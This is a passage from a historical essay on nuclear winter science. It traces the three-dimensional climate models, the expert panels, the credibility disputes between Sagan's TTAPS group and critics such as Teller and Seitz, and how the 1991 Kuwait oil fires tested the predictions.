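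The record is clearer about American war planning, at least up to 1985. Palomar reported that planners preparing detailed attacks still did not consider how much smoke or dust a given target or warhead would produce, two years after the TTAPS paper. Their predecessors had left out fire in much the same way.

The treaties do not look like an attempt to get below a climatic threshold either. The 1987 agreement abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km but did not cover the long-range arsenals. The 1991 treaty on those arsenals allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, for a total of 12,000, six times the top of Sagan's range.

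## Three-dimensional models and expert panels, 1984 to 1990

While officials argued over what nuclear winter meant for strategy, climate modellers replaced the single column of air in the TTAPS calculation with three-dimensional models of the atmosphere and its winds. By 1986 they expected a summer war to cool the northern continents much less, on average, than TTAPS had first calculated, but the smoke to rise higher and last longer.

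A general circulation model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid of boxes. It calculates the pressure, temperature, wind, moisture and cloud in each box, then moves forward a short time and repeats the calculation. Meteorologists had developed such models to study weather and climate, and several of them reproduced the present climate realistically. The boxes were a few hundred kilometres wide, so modellers had to represent anything smaller, such as a thundercloud, with an approximate formula.

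### Oceans and winds

Covey, Schneider and Thompson's *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war* (1984) was one of the first three-dimensional calculations. The three worked at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado and used a model with nine atmospheric layers. In the model, they filled the lowest 10 km of the northern middle latitudes with enough smoke to absorb about 95 percent of the light from an overhead sun. This amount was close to the 180 Tg of smoke that a National Academies panel assumed for its baseline war.

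The panel reported that ten days later in the model, land between 30 and 60 degrees north had cooled by an average of 26 °C in summer and 17 °C in spring. *Global Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War* (1985), a review of the research at Livermore, gives about 25 °C for summer but only about 10 °C for spring and a few degrees for winter. The two spring figures may cover different areas or periods.

After allowing for the season, the panel found that average cooling over the continents was one-third to one-half as great in the newer models as in one-dimensional models such as TTAPS, mainly because air from the sea warmed the land. In the middle of the continents, however, temperatures fell about as far as in the older models and could drop below freezing within days.

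Scientists could therefore describe the same results differently. In *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, Turco (1986) wrote that the new temperature declines, properly compared, were "very similar" to those in the TTAPS paper. The Livermore scientists stressed that average cooling over land was significantly smaller. Both descriptions are fair if Turco was comparing the interiors of continents.

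The model also showed how smoke could change the winds. Warm air normally rises near the equator and sinks to the north and south of it, in two loops that limit the exchange of air between the hemispheres. In the spring and summer simulations, the sun heated the southern edge of the smoke so strongly that a single large loop replaced these two. Air rose at the edge of the smoke and flowed south across the equator at up to 400 km a day, fast enough to bring smoke to the southern subtropics in a week or two. TTAPS had suspected something like this might happen. In winter, the heating was too weak to produce the single loop.

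However, Covey and colleagues had fixed the smoke in place, so these winds could not move it. They also left out the daily cycle of sunlight. Holding the sun at an average height exaggerates the darkness, because a lot of light can get through moderately thick smoke around noon, when the light's path through it is shortest.

Scientists disagreed about the effect of another omission, the scattering of sunlight by smoke. The Academies panel thought that scattering, together with dust, would probably make the ground colder by reflecting more light to space. The Livermore scientists expected it to reduce the cooling, since most scattered light continues downwards. In *Atmospheric effects of nuclear war aerosols in general circulation model simulations*, Thompson, Ramaswamy and Covey (1987) later added scattering and the smoke's absorption of infrared radiation to the model.

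### Letting the smoke move and rise

Michael MacCracken and John Walton at Livermore simulated how winds carried the smoke and rain removed it. They coupled a two-layer model of the atmosphere to a program that followed about 10,000 parcels of air, each with its own load of smoke. In their main simulation, they released 150 Tg of smoke in July over two areas in the United States, one in Europe and two in the Soviet Union.

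On the first day, the optical depth reached 50 over parts of Europe and Asia, while most of the hemisphere was still clear. By the tenth day the smoke had spread widely but remained patchy. Average temperatures between the eleventh and twentieth days fell by as much as 35 °C in parts of Asia. North America cooled far less, because the winds in this simulation replaced much of its smoke with clean air from the Pacific. In the central United States, temperatures dropped sharply, recovered almost to normal, then fell again as new patches of smoke arrived.

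A tenth as much smoke, 15 Tg, barely affected temperatures once it had spread out, although dense patches caused local cooling in the first days. In related simulations with fixed smoke, cooling across the hemisphere nearly disappeared when the scientists cut the smoke to between a quarter and a third of the TTAPS amount. That reduction was well within the range of error in the smoke estimates.

Rain was one of the weakest parts of the calculation. MacCracken and Walton tied the removal of smoke to that of water vapour, which stays in the air for a little over a week. They assumed that rain would wash out large particles faster than water vapour is removed, and small ones more slowly, but they had no simple way of checking either assumption. Their model also spread rain evenly over each large box, whereas real downpours are local and would probably leave the smoke patchier.

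Their model did not let heated smoke rise into the stratosphere. Robert Malone and his colleagues at Los Alamos simulated this self-lofting with a 20-layer model. Levi and Rothman describe a July simulation in which Malone's group released 170 Tg of smoke between 2 and 5 km above the ground. Sunlight heated the smoke and some of it rose to between 15 and 25 km, far above the rain. After three weeks, ten times as much smoke remained as in a comparison simulation with particles that did not absorb sunlight. In the January simulations, the difference was threefold.

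This result weakened a common reason for doubting nuclear winter, that rain would clear the smoke within weeks. Even if city fires did not push their smoke into the stratosphere, sunlight could lift part of it there afterwards. The result also meant that the Livermore simulation with 15 Tg could not show whether a small amount of smoke was harmless, because none of the smoke in the simulation could rise to a height where it might last.

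The main simulations are hard to compare directly because they used different amounts of smoke and their cooling was reported in different ways. The table includes the early Soviet model, which began with about four times as much smoke as the Academies panel's baseline.

| Study | Smoke | Season | Treatment of the smoke | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksandrov and Stenchikov, Moscow | About 720 Tg | Annual average | Amount and position set in advance | Up to 22 °C on average around the globe at 65° north; more than 40 °C in patches of land |
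| Covey and colleagues | About 180 Tg | Summer | Fixed in place | About 26 °C on average over land |
| Covey and colleagues | About 180 Tg | Spring | Fixed in place | 10 to 17 °C on average over land, depending on the account |
| MacCracken and Walton, Livermore | 150 Tg | July | Moves and rains out | Up to 35 °C in parts of Asia, far less in North America |
| MacCracken and Walton, Livermore | 15 Tg | July | Moves and rains out | Almost none after the smoke spreads; local cooling before then |
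| Malone and colleagues, Los Alamos | 170 Tg | July | Moves, rains out and rises | Up to 35 °C over land, in Turco's summary of this and two similar models |

The Livermore scientists called the agreement among the models "somewhat deceptive", because most of the groups had kept the original assumptions about how much smoke a war would produce. In 1985 they still could not say whether substantial cooling was likely or only a remote possibility.

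### "Nuclear autumn"

*Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986) presented the milder estimates in *Foreign Affairs*, which had published Sagan's argument for deep cuts. Thompson and Schneider had both worked on the 1984 study in *Nature*. They wrote that the "global apocalyptic conclusions" of the original hypothesis now had a "vanishingly low level of probability", and that this greatly weakened any argument for drastic arms cuts that rested on nuclear winter alone. Critics of Sagan soon used the article against him.

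Several changes in the calculations, including the ocean's warmth and the noon sun, had pointed towards less cooling. Modellers now also had to consider how smoke particles stick together. The Livermore scientists estimated that this might reduce the particles' power to block sunlight by up to 40 percent in the first week. Larger clumps, especially long chains of soot, also absorb more infrared radiation and return some of the heat the ground loses.

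The milder result became known as "nuclear autumn" because average summer temperatures would fall to about those of autumn. In one Livermore simulation with evenly spread smoke, July days in the central United States were slightly cooler than normal July nights. People could survive that easily enough, but the scientists noted that crops might not do so well.

Thompson and Schneider warned that such cooling could still damage farming and food supplies far from the fighting. Many crops fail at temperatures well above freezing. For example, a few nights at about 15 °C while the pollen is forming can leave rice plants sterile.

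Smoke could also disrupt the summer monsoon. The monsoon depends on land becoming warmer than the sea, so that air rises over the land and draws in moist air from the ocean. Smoke would cool the land and warm the air high above it, weakening both the temperature contrast and the rising currents. Farmers in South Asia could lose much of their rain even if local temperatures fell only slightly.

### The National Research Council panel

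The Defense Department asked for an independent assessment in early 1983, months before Sagan's article in *Parade*. The National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academies, appointed the panel, and Sagan and Weinberger both later cited its conclusions. The panel's report, *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985), lists 18 members and identifies the Defense Nuclear Agency as the funder.

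George Carrier, a Harvard applied mathematician who had studied firestorms, chaired the panel, with the retired vice admiral William Moran as his deputy. Turco and Toon were members, so two of the TTAPS authors helped assess their own work. John Birks, co-author of the 1982 smoke paper, also served. The other members included a second retired admiral, a Los Alamos scientist, two government geologists and several physicists, one of whom, Jonathan Katz, later objected to Sagan's use of the report. The panel's members had much more varied backgrounds than the TTAPS group.

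The panel assumed a war of 6,500 megatons, about half of the world's arsenals. About 1,500 megatons would fall on military, economic and political targets in or near some 1,000 of the largest urban areas. The panel estimated that the war would produce 180 Tg of smoke, 150 Tg from cities and 30 Tg from forests, but gave a range of 20 to 650 Tg. It expected cooling to weaken quickly if the total was below 40 to 50 Tg, which was within that range.

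The panel had chosen middle values for its baseline and plausible limits on either side, without assigning probabilities. Levi and Rothman instead gave each factor in the smoke calculation a range, treated every value within it as equally likely, and combined the results. Their total ran from 4 to 318 Tg, two standard deviations either side of the average. The range was less precise than it looks, since nobody had evidence that all the values were equally likely.

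Some scientists who reviewed the draft thought the panel should publish no numbers. They argued that readers would misunderstand even carefully qualified results, and that the only valid conclusion was that nobody could yet calculate the atmospheric effects of nuclear war. The panel disagreed because it thought the stakes were too high to wait for a strong scientific case, and because readers might take a report without conclusions as a refutation of the idea. Doing the calculations also forced the panel to consider every important factor and helped it identify the ones that most needed research.

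The panel settled on calling severe effects over much of the northern temperate zone a "clear possibility". Frank Press, the Council's chairman, wrote in the foreword that much of the basic information needed to judge their likelihood and extent "simply does not exist", and called the report an interim statement. In *The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study*, a covering memo to Edward Teller and other Livermore colleagues, Knox (1984) was relieved that the report was "as good as it is". But he thought it had played down the uncertainty about smoke from fires, which might be greater than the uncertainty about what happened to the particles afterwards.

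The government had asked the panel only about the atmosphere, not about fallout, crops or society, so the panel could not say how many people the cooling might kill.

### SCOPE and the United Nations

The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), part of the International Council of Scientific Unions, took on that wider question. It held workshops around the world and published its study in two volumes. Pittock and five colleagues, including Turco and Ackerman from TTAPS, Crutzen, and MacCracken from Livermore, wrote the volume on physics and the atmosphere. They were among the most experienced people in the field, and several had already published their own estimates.

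SCOPE said it had looked for a "middle ground" between "minimum" and "worst case" analyses. It considered a war with more than 12,000 warheads and a total yield of about 6,000 megatons. It expected 50 to 150 Tg of smoke, including about 30 Tg of soot, to stay in the air after rain had removed some early on.

The separate figure for soot reflected a shift in researchers' concern from forests, which had dominated Crutzen and Birks's calculation but were now a secondary source, to oil, plastics, rubber and asphalt. Soot makes up only about a tenth of forest smoke but half or more of the smoke from these other materials. Turco estimated that about 400 Tg of plastics and synthetic fibres were in use in the United States, Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan, and thought their smoke alone might noticeably disturb the climate if enough burned.

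Oil and its products were also concentrated in relatively few places. SCOPE calculated that burning almost everything in fewer than 100 of the largest industrial cities would consume a quarter or more of the combustible material in the developed world. The calculation supported Sagan's point that the choice of targets mattered more than total megatonnage, but it assumed that nearly all the fuel in those cities would burn.

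For a war between spring and early autumn, the physical volume gave these estimates, in the summary that Turco reprinted:

- Land beneath dense smoke could cool by 20 to 40 °C within a few days.
- Average summer temperatures in the northern middle latitudes could fall to those of autumn or early winter for weeks.
- Smoke could reach the Southern Hemisphere in one or two weeks, where the cooling would probably be no more than several degrees at first.
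- Smoke that rose high enough could stay up for a year or more and cool the world by several degrees.
- The monsoon could almost disappear in the first weeks, and the Asian and African monsoons might remain weaker afterwards.

The effects would be milder in winter. Many northern regions might have weather hard to distinguish from an unusually severe winter, although they would all have it at the same time. SCOPE's list is consistent with both nuclear winter and nuclear autumn, because SCOPE expected severe cold under thick patches of smoke and more moderate cooling on average.

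SCOPE used "could" in most of its estimates and seldom gave their probability. It assumed that rain would remove 30 to 50 percent of the smoke in the first day, and called this a major uncertainty in every current assessment. It still thought the remaining problems in the climate models "probably do not affect the general character" of the result. That confidence was reasonable for a given quantity of smoke lofted several kilometres into the air, but less secure for the war as a whole, because nobody had measured emissions from fires of the necessary size and intensity.

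The United Nations General Assembly asked for a study at the end of 1985. The Secretary-General appointed an international group of experts, who reviewed existing research instead of building a new model, and published *Study on the Climatic and Other Global Effects of Nuclear War* in 1988. They considered the evidence conclusive that a major nuclear war would carry a high risk of global environmental disruption. The risk would be greatest if the attacks struck large cities and industrial centres during the northern summer.

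The UN group thought the remaining uncertainties were unlikely to overturn these general conclusions. This was firmer than the American panel's "clear possibility", but it was still a claim about risk, not a forecast of a particular temperature. Four more years of modelling had made the group's confidence about the climate more reasonable. The case for confidence about the smoke had improved less, so the group's findings were strongest as a warning about wars in which many cities burned.

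### The TTAPS reassessment of 1990

In January 1990 the five TTAPS authors reviewed their theory in *Climate and Smoke*, a paper in *Science*. For the amounts of soot they thought most likely in a full-scale war, they now expected midsummer land temperatures in the northern middle latitudes to fall by an average of 10 to 20 °C. Some places might cool by as much as 35 °C, and parts of the continents could freeze in summer.

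Later work did not support the best-known claim, that land temperatures would fall on average to about −23 °C and stay below freezing for months. This was partly because the 1983 model started at 13 °C, an annual average, whereas the middle of a continent is much warmer in July. A fall of 15 °C from 25 °C would leave the temperature at 10 °C, which is cold for summer but above freezing.

The 1983 paper had also contained most of the correction. It estimated that the oceans would reduce the baseline's cooling to about 25 °C inland and 11 °C on the coasts, not far from the 1990 average of 10 to 20 °C. Scientists who had read the whole paper had less reason to be surprised by the 1990 figure than people who knew only the headline temperature.

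Every major three-dimensional model supported the basic mechanism, in which a large amount of dark smoke, high in the air in summer, would cool the land beneath it. Modeling now also showed that sunlight would lift the smoke and keep it in the air longer, and it supported the 1983 suggestion that smoke could reach the Southern Hemisphere.

In some respects the theory had become more worrying. The authors added disruption of the monsoon and severe damage to the northern ozone layer to the list of dangers. Smaller warheads had seemed to reduce the threat to ozone, but rising soot would renew it by heating the stratosphere and changing its winds and chemistry.

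It had become harder to argue from the 100-megaton war that a small attack could cause a nuclear winter. Levi and Rothman had pointed out in 1985 that TTAPS assumed, for this case, nearly ten times as much smoke from city centres as its baseline assumptions would have given. They also calculated that the attack, though small in megatons, would have to burn the centres of virtually every city of more than 100,000 people in the developed countries, with a combined population of more than 500 million.

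The revised TTAPS estimate of average cooling was lower, but still enough to destroy or severely reduce the northern harvest, judging by the US government's 1988 crop review.

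## The dispute over the scientists' credibility, 1984 to 1991

By 1990 the climate models supported the basic mechanism of nuclear winter, but outside the field the theory had a reputation for being exaggerated. Critics had attacked the physics, the way the TTAPS group announced its results, and the political purpose they saw behind the work. Many made several of these criticisms at once, so readers could easily dismiss a sound one because it appeared alongside weaker ones.

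### Rain, oceans and a "nuclear summer"

Edward Teller published his doubts about nuclear winter in *Nature* on 23 August 1984. The same issue carried an exchange between the atmospheric physicist S. Fred Singer and Starley Thompson's group on whether the effect was real, and a paper by the climatologist Alan Robock, who found that snow and ice would prolong the cooling. Teller was a leading advocate of missile defence, and according to Smithsonian magazine he took personal offence at the TTAPS conclusions because they implied that such a defence was bound to fail.

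Teller's best argument was that the water in the air weighs at least 10,000 times as much as the smoke in the TTAPS baseline war, and that evaporation and rain replace all of that water in about a week. He therefore doubted that smoke could stay in the lower atmosphere for weeks or months, according to Maccabee, who reported the argument with approval. Joyce Penner, who led Livermore's research on smoke, had run a simulation that supported this argument. In it, half the smoke that reached the stratosphere after a one-megaton explosion soon sank back into the weather below. Penner estimated that the other half carried almost three times the moisture needed to make rain.

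The comparison of masses proves little by itself, because soot blocks the visible light that water vapour lets through. The argument about rain was more serious, but it depended on the atmosphere continuing to produce rain as usual. Crutzen and Birks had already questioned whether it would, and in the Los Alamos simulations some of the smoke rose above the rain. Teller's objection remained open for the first hours of a fire, when its own cloud might rain out more of the smoke than in the Air Force's simulations.

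Maccabee also argued that the 225 Tg of smoke in the TTAPS baseline was about as much as the world already emitted every year without catastrophe. But ordinary smoke enters the air gradually and washes out quickly. If it lasts a week, a yearly emission of 225 Tg keeps only about 4 Tg in the air at any time, whereas TTAPS assumed that nearly all of its smoke would be in the air at once.

Singer thought the first effect of a nuclear war might be warming. In a later essay for the Independent Institute, he wrote that the fireballs would carry water vapour into the stratosphere, where it would form thin ice clouds like the trails behind aircraft. These clouds let in much of the sunlight and trap infrared radiation from the ground, so he expected a "nuclear summer". The mechanism is real, but warming did not outweigh the loss of sunlight under thick, high smoke in any of the major three-dimensional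 models.

Other technical objections were more successful. Critics said that the smoke would be patchy, that the sea would warm the land, and that smoke from fires starting over days or weeks would lower temperatures less than smoke released all at once. The first two points helped lower estimates of average cooling. Craig Chandler, a forest fire specialist, thought TTAPS had overestimated wildfire smoke by a factor of two or more, and the National Research Council panel later cut the estimate by more than half. Some weapons experts thought TTAPS had exaggerated the total amount of smoke tenfold, which the panel's wide range of estimates did not quite rule out.

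Some critics made errors as basic as any they found. They compared nuclear war to volcanic eruptions that had cooled the Earth only slightly, although volcanic dust absorbs far less sunlight than soot. The sociologist of science Brian Martin also noted in *Nuclear winter: science and politics* (1988) that the critics had not built their own models. They could show that the TTAPS result was uncertain, but they had no comparable calculation showing that a large war would not harm the climate.

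### Maddox and the order of publication

John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, objected that the publicity had come before the group had published enough of its work for others to judge it. His comment "Nuclear winter not yet established" appeared on 1 March 1984, in the same issue as Covey and colleagues' three-dimensional calculation. Maddox had distrusted predictions of environmental disaster for years and had written a 1972 book against them, *The Doomsday Syndrome*. But his journal published important work on both sides.

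He had good grounds for his complaint. The TTAPS paper in *Science* covered dozens of war scenarios and three linked models in ten pages. To check the result, a reader needed to know how much fuel the group had assumed in each kind of district and how much of it became smoke. This mattered for the 100-megaton attack, which Sagan described to the public in October 1983. Critics were still drawing attention to its unusually high smoke estimates in 1985, when the idea that 100 megatons could cause a nuclear winter was already well known.

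The group replied in *Nature* that September with *"Nuclear winter" to be taken seriously* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1984), which cited their earlier research on volcanoes and the new three-dimensional results. They could also point to the private review of April 1983, which answered the charge that nobody had checked the calculations but did not help scientists who had not been invited. Later modelling could not settle Maddox's objection either, because a correct result may still reach the public before other experts can test it.

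The organisers of the Washington conference excluded nuclear strategy from the programme because they thought it would distract from the scientific message. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader nevertheless asked Sagan whether a successful first strike would amount to suicide, a subject Sagan was about to address in an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. According to the transcript quoted by Martin, Sagan said that this was a policy question and that he did not want to discuss it at length. When Nader pressed him, he answered that there was "an excellent chance" that a nation making such an attack would have committed suicide.

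Martin argued that scientists had a reason to insist on the boundary between science and strategy. They were the recognised experts in science and hard to attack there, but in strategy they lacked training, long experience and access to secrets. Sagan wanted to keep his scientific authority while drawing conclusions about strategy. This helps to explain why strategists resented his conclusions, though it does not make them wrong.

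### Seitz and the charge of political science

Russell Seitz, an associate of Harvard's Center for International Affairs, made the political case against nuclear winter in the autumn of 1986 in "In from the cold: 'nuclear winter' melts down", an essay in the foreign policy journal *The National Interest*. The *Wall Street Journal* printed a version for a much larger audience. Seitz argued that the peace movement had prompted the research, and that TTAPS had chosen assumptions to get the result it wanted and had avoided proper peer review. He called the outcome "the advertising of mere conjecture as hard fact". He also feared for NATO's strategy of flexible response, which relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons first if a conventional defence failed.

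Martin did not share Seitz's politics, but he found evidence for parts of this argument. He thought the peace movement had created the setting in which *Ambio* asked for the original study and reporters welcomed the results. In the mid-1970s, when the movement was weak, the scientists who warned that nuclear war could destroy the ozone layer ran no large campaign and got comparatively little attention. He also pointed out that the TTAPS scenarios covered a huge range of megatonnage but often produced similar amounts of smoke. This made nuclear winter look less dependent on the choice of targets than it was.

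Martin's criticism of the biologists was harsher. He objected that they had applied the temperatures TTAPS calculated for land to the whole globe. He also wrote that they had not considered that rich countries could stretch their food supplies by eating grain instead of feeding it to animals, or that poor countries could replace export crops with food. They named no place where people might survive, and Martin suggested Tasmania, a southern island with hydroelectric power, a small population and many sheep. He found that the paper raised human extinction in its summary and conclusion but never discussed it in the main text.

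The biologists' use of a 10,000-megaton war has a more innocent explanation than Seitz's theory suggests. Michael MacCracken of Livermore told Martin that this had been the baseline in the TTAPS draft. After receiving comments, the group corrected a twofold error in the density of the smoke and halved the size of the war, and the two changes cancelled out. The biologists kept the larger war, which was now a severe case. The new figure of 5,000 megatons was close to the 5,742 in *Ambio*'s scenario, which people outside the group had designed, so TTAPS may have had a reason to halve the war other than preserving its result.

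The evidence does not support the claim that TTAPS rigged its calculation. Livermore had estimated nearly as much smoke, and the Air Force's reviewers had judged the group's choices moderate. TTAPS had also left out the self-lofting of smoke, which would have strengthened its case. Seitz's phrase "worst-case analysis run amok" describes the biologists' paper much better than the TTAPS paper.

In letters replying to Seitz, the TTAPS group defended the peer review of its work, cited supporting studies, and attacked his standing. Turco called him "actually a stock investment consultant" who was dabbling in atmospheric physics and had never been the main author of a peer-reviewed scientific work. The group contrasted this with the American Physical Society's Leo Szilard Award, which it had shared with Crutzen and Birks. Seitz's employment had no bearing on whether the smoke estimates were right,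 and Martin found that Turco was wrong on several points: Seitz had a faculty appointment at Harvard, had been director of technology assessment at the investment firm, and had been principal author of peer-reviewed work.

### Quotations from famous physicists

Seitz also quoted eminent scientists who had apparently ridiculed the TTAPS study. Writers still repeat some of these remarks, especially those attributed to Freeman Dyson and Richard Feynman. Martin wrote to the scientists to ask whether the quotations were accurate.

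Seitz quoted Dyson as calling the study atrocious science. Dyson answered that the quotation was incorrect and did not reflect his views. He did not believe he had said it, but could not prove that he hadn't. Martin added that a book Dyson published in 1988 seemed to confirm Seitz's general reading of his opinion. Seitz also quoted Feynman as doubting that the authors knew what they were talking about, and Feynman could not remember whether the words were exact. Neither quotation is therefore a reliable record of what the man said, and the one attributed to Dyson should appear only with his denial.

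Jonathan Katz, who had served on the National Research Council panel, confirmed that he had called nuclear winter "humbug". The physicist Victor Weisskopf did not remember saying that the science was terrible but the psychology perhaps good. He thought he might have called the science "unreliable", and he still held that view, although he found nuclear winter "rather plausible".

TTAPS was not careful with quotations either. Seitz had reported, citing Kosta Tsipis of MIT, that a Soviet scientist had called such models toys. The TTAPS letter stated that Tsipis "flatly denies the whole thing". In a memo a month later, Tsipis explained that a Soviet scientist at the meeting had criticised the use of climate models, during a discussion of the one-dimensional model. Tsipis thought Seitz had wrongly applied the remark to three-dimensional models, but Seitz disputed this. Sagan and Tsipis had agreed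 to leave out this distinction as too hard to explain to newspaper readers, and the published letter simplified the matter further, to a complete denial.

Katz, who had published on nuclear winter, was the only active researcher on the subject among these physicists. The physicists' opinions were poor evidence about smoke, but both sides fought over them because newspaper readers could judge a famous name more easily than a model. George Rathjens of MIT objected instead to how scientists had presented the work. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a restatement of Seitz's case, quotes Rathjens as calling nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public".

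### The forecast for Kuwait

Arguments about nuclear winter had always concerned an event that nobody could observe, but in January 1991 Iraq's threat to burn Kuwait's oil wells allowed some of the same scientists to make a public forecast that would soon be tested. On 22 January, after the first wells had caught fire, Sagan debated Singer on the television programme *Nightline*. Zimmer (1992) reported in the magazine *Discover* that Sagan compared the likely effects with those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which had ruined harvests in Europe and North America. Sagan said this "seems to be in the cards" for South Asia.

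Eight days later, the Los Angeles Times printed Sagan's forecast in *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991). The soot would rise by self-lofting and might cover all of South Asia, and perhaps 20 to 40 percent of the Northern Hemisphere. A single freezing night could destroy the Asian rice crop. The article acknowledged that nobody could be certain of this, but called the danger to the food supply of hundreds of millions of people "likely enough that it should affect the war plans" of both sides.

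Turco had made the estimate by scaling down the methods used for nuclear winter. He calculated that much of the smoke might rise almost to the stratosphere and that the Middle East could cool by a few degrees. The smoke over the rest of the hemisphere would be too thin to notice. The prediction of famine depended mainly on the monsoon. Summer heat over the Tibetan plateau helps to draw in moist ocean air, and Sagan and his colleagues feared that cooling the plateau by even two degrees might shut off the rain.

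Singer expected the smoke to rise only about 900 metres and to rain out within three to five days. Richard Small, who had earlier reduced the estimates of wildfire smoke, thought most of the smoke would stay below about 3 km. British and German modellers expected local cooling but an undisturbed monsoon. MacCracken compared the worst plausible cloud to a bad day at the Los Angeles airport, according to *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, a news summary of the forecasts. He was a leading researcher on nuclear winter, so that science did not in itself lead to Sagan's prediction.

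In late February the retreating Iraqi army set fire to more than 600 wells, storage tanks and refineries. Two research aircraft flew through the smoke between 16 May and 12 June, when about 4.6 million barrels of oil were burning every day. Hobbs and Radke (1992), in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, published the results in *Science*:

- They never found smoke above about 6 km. The stratosphere there began at about 13 km.
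- The smoke absorbed 75 to 80 percent of the sunlight in parts of the Gulf, and only about 10 percent got through its thickest parts.
- The fires released about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, roughly a twentieth of some worst-case predictions.
- Water condensed readily on the particles, so clouds and rain probably removed them within days.

Smoke from the Kuwaiti oil fires did cool the area beneath it. Bahrain, about 400 km away, had its coldest May in 35 years, about 4 °C below normal. But the monsoon still arrived. Thomas Sullivan of Livermore suspected that the smoke had increased rainfall in parts of Asia, though he based this on a simulation made after the event.

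Singer was much closer than Sagan on how long the smoke would last and how far its effects would reach, although he greatly underestimated how high it would rise. Sagan was also right to reject King Hussein of Jordan's warning that carbon dioxide from the fires would speed up global warming. He had answered that there would be far too little of it, and the Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992) reported that the fires produced about 2 percent of the world's emissions while they burned.

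A rough calculation shows how far the forecast missed. The fires put about 12,000 tonnes of particles of all kinds into the air each day. If the particles stayed up for five days, the air would hold 60,000 tonnes of them. Spread over 20 percent of the Northern Hemisphere, with each gram blocking 5 square metres of light, they would have an optical depth of about 0.006 and block about 0.6 percent of direct overhead sunlight. Blocking even a tenth of that sunlight would have taken about 18 times as much smoke. The forecast could have come true only if the fires had produced far more smoke or the smoke had stayed up for months.

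### Oil wells and burning cities

The *Dallas Morning News* reported that the outcome of the Kuwait oil fires did not prove the nuclear winter theory wrong. The fires were separate flames scattered across several oil fields, whereas a firestorm in a city concentrates its heat in one column. Their plumes merged only after they had begun to thin, and were not hot enough to break through the layers of stable air low over the Gulf. The wells also brought up brine with the oil, so salt made up about 30 percent of the particles in the combined plume and made the smoke paler. The fires produced less than 1 percent of the smoke expected from a full-scale nuclear war.

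The fires did provide evidence about some of the assumptions behind nuclear winter. The 1990 TTAPS paper assumed that 3 to 10 percent of burning petroleum would become soot, averaging 6 percent. Hobbs and Radke measured only 0.3 to 0.6 percent in the combined plumes. Pools of burning oil, which are more like the oil fires of a nuclear war, gave 1.6 and 2.8 percent. TTAPS attributed about 34 percent of its soot to petroleum, so replacing the 6 percent average with either pool measurement would cut the total soot by about 18 to 25 percent. The correction is substantial but small compared with the other uncertainties about smoke, and it is based on only two pools.

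Kuwait's smoke was paler than scientists had expected from oil but, if anything, slightly darker than the smoke in the nuclear winter calculations. In the combined plume, the particles scattered 50 to 60 percent of the light they intercepted and absorbed the rest. TTAPS had assumed that the mixed smoke of burning cities would scatter 60 to 65 percent.

The evidence on self-lofting was mixed. Near noon, sunlight was heating the smoke at a rate of about 25 °C a day, and the researchers saw some of it rise. But it stayed below 6 km even after travelling 1,600 km in two days, so strong heating alone was not enough to send a diluted plume into the stratosphere. This counts against the assumption that any large quantity of black smoke will lift itself above the rain, though it is weaker evidence about a denser cloud that starts higher.

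Turco told Zimmer that comparisons with nuclear winter were "irrelevant" because the fires were so much smaller. He also blamed television, where qualifications get lost and a scientist ends up tied to a single prediction. Both points have some merit, but his own estimate used the nuclear winter methods. The *Los Angeles Times* article also had room for qualifications and included several, followed by a request that governments reconsider their war plans.

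In *The Demon-Haunted World*, Sagan later listed his prediction about Kuwait among his mistakes. He recalled that the Gulf had been pitch black at noon and temperatures there had dropped by 4 to 6 °C, but little smoke had reached the stratosphere and Asia had been spared. "I did not sufficiently stress the uncertainty of the calculations," he wrote. This was a fair account of the error in presentation, but it did not explain why he had preferred his group's estimate to the milder ones other modellers were offering at the time.

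### How historians and sociologists explain the quarrel

Martin thought both camps' technical choices reflected their political outlook. The proponents set out to show that a catastrophe was possible, so they studied severe cases. The critics wanted estimates of the most likely outcome and expected the proponents to prove that a nuclear winter would happen. Many participants had taken similar positions in earlier disputes. Paul Ehrlich had warned of a population disaster, while Singer had disputed the danger that supersonic airliners posed to ozone.

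This explains why the two sides could read the same evidence so differently, but Martin deliberately did not judge which side was scientifically correct. He treated Singer's warming and the TTAPS cooling as the same kind of claim, although later models supported only the cooling. He did add that the cold and the dark would be no less real for having been used as a political tool.

*An Icy Feud in Planetary Science* (Ross, 2022) traces the conflict between Sagan and Teller to their different ideas of what science is for. Teller practised what Ross calls "terraformational science", which served the nation and valued military and corporate power as means to control the environment. Sagan's "transplanetary science" was concerned with civilisation as a whole and treated the Earth as one planet among others. Ross finds that the two men later argued about global warming in nearly the same terms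 as they had about nuclear winter. This is good evidence that their general outlook shaped their positions on nuclear winter, but the study covers two unusual men in the years up to 1984. It cannot explain why a physicist such as Weisskopf could welcome the psychological effect of nuclear winter and still call the science unreliable.

In *Merchants of Doubt*, Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway give more weight to organised interests. Smithsonian magazine quotes their argument that supporters of missile defence "decided to attack the messenger", first Sagan and then science in general. In 1984 a small group of physicists and astronomers who favoured missile defence founded the George C. Marshall Institute. The institute, led by Robert Jastrow, pressed news organisations to balance critical reports with favourable ones, and later used the same tactic against climate science. This account fits the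 political reception of nuclear winter better than Martin's symmetrical one, since the supporters of existing policy had money, offices and government contracts to defend. But it does not fit critics such as Thompson and Schneider, who had helped to establish the theory before they reduced its estimates, and who resisted attempts to use their article as a refutation.

Lawrence Badash, who wrote a history of the controversy, noted that critics faulted Sagan for strutting on television, which made most scientists uncomfortable. Personal dislike may have made colleagues slower to defend him, but it cannot explain the technical objections.

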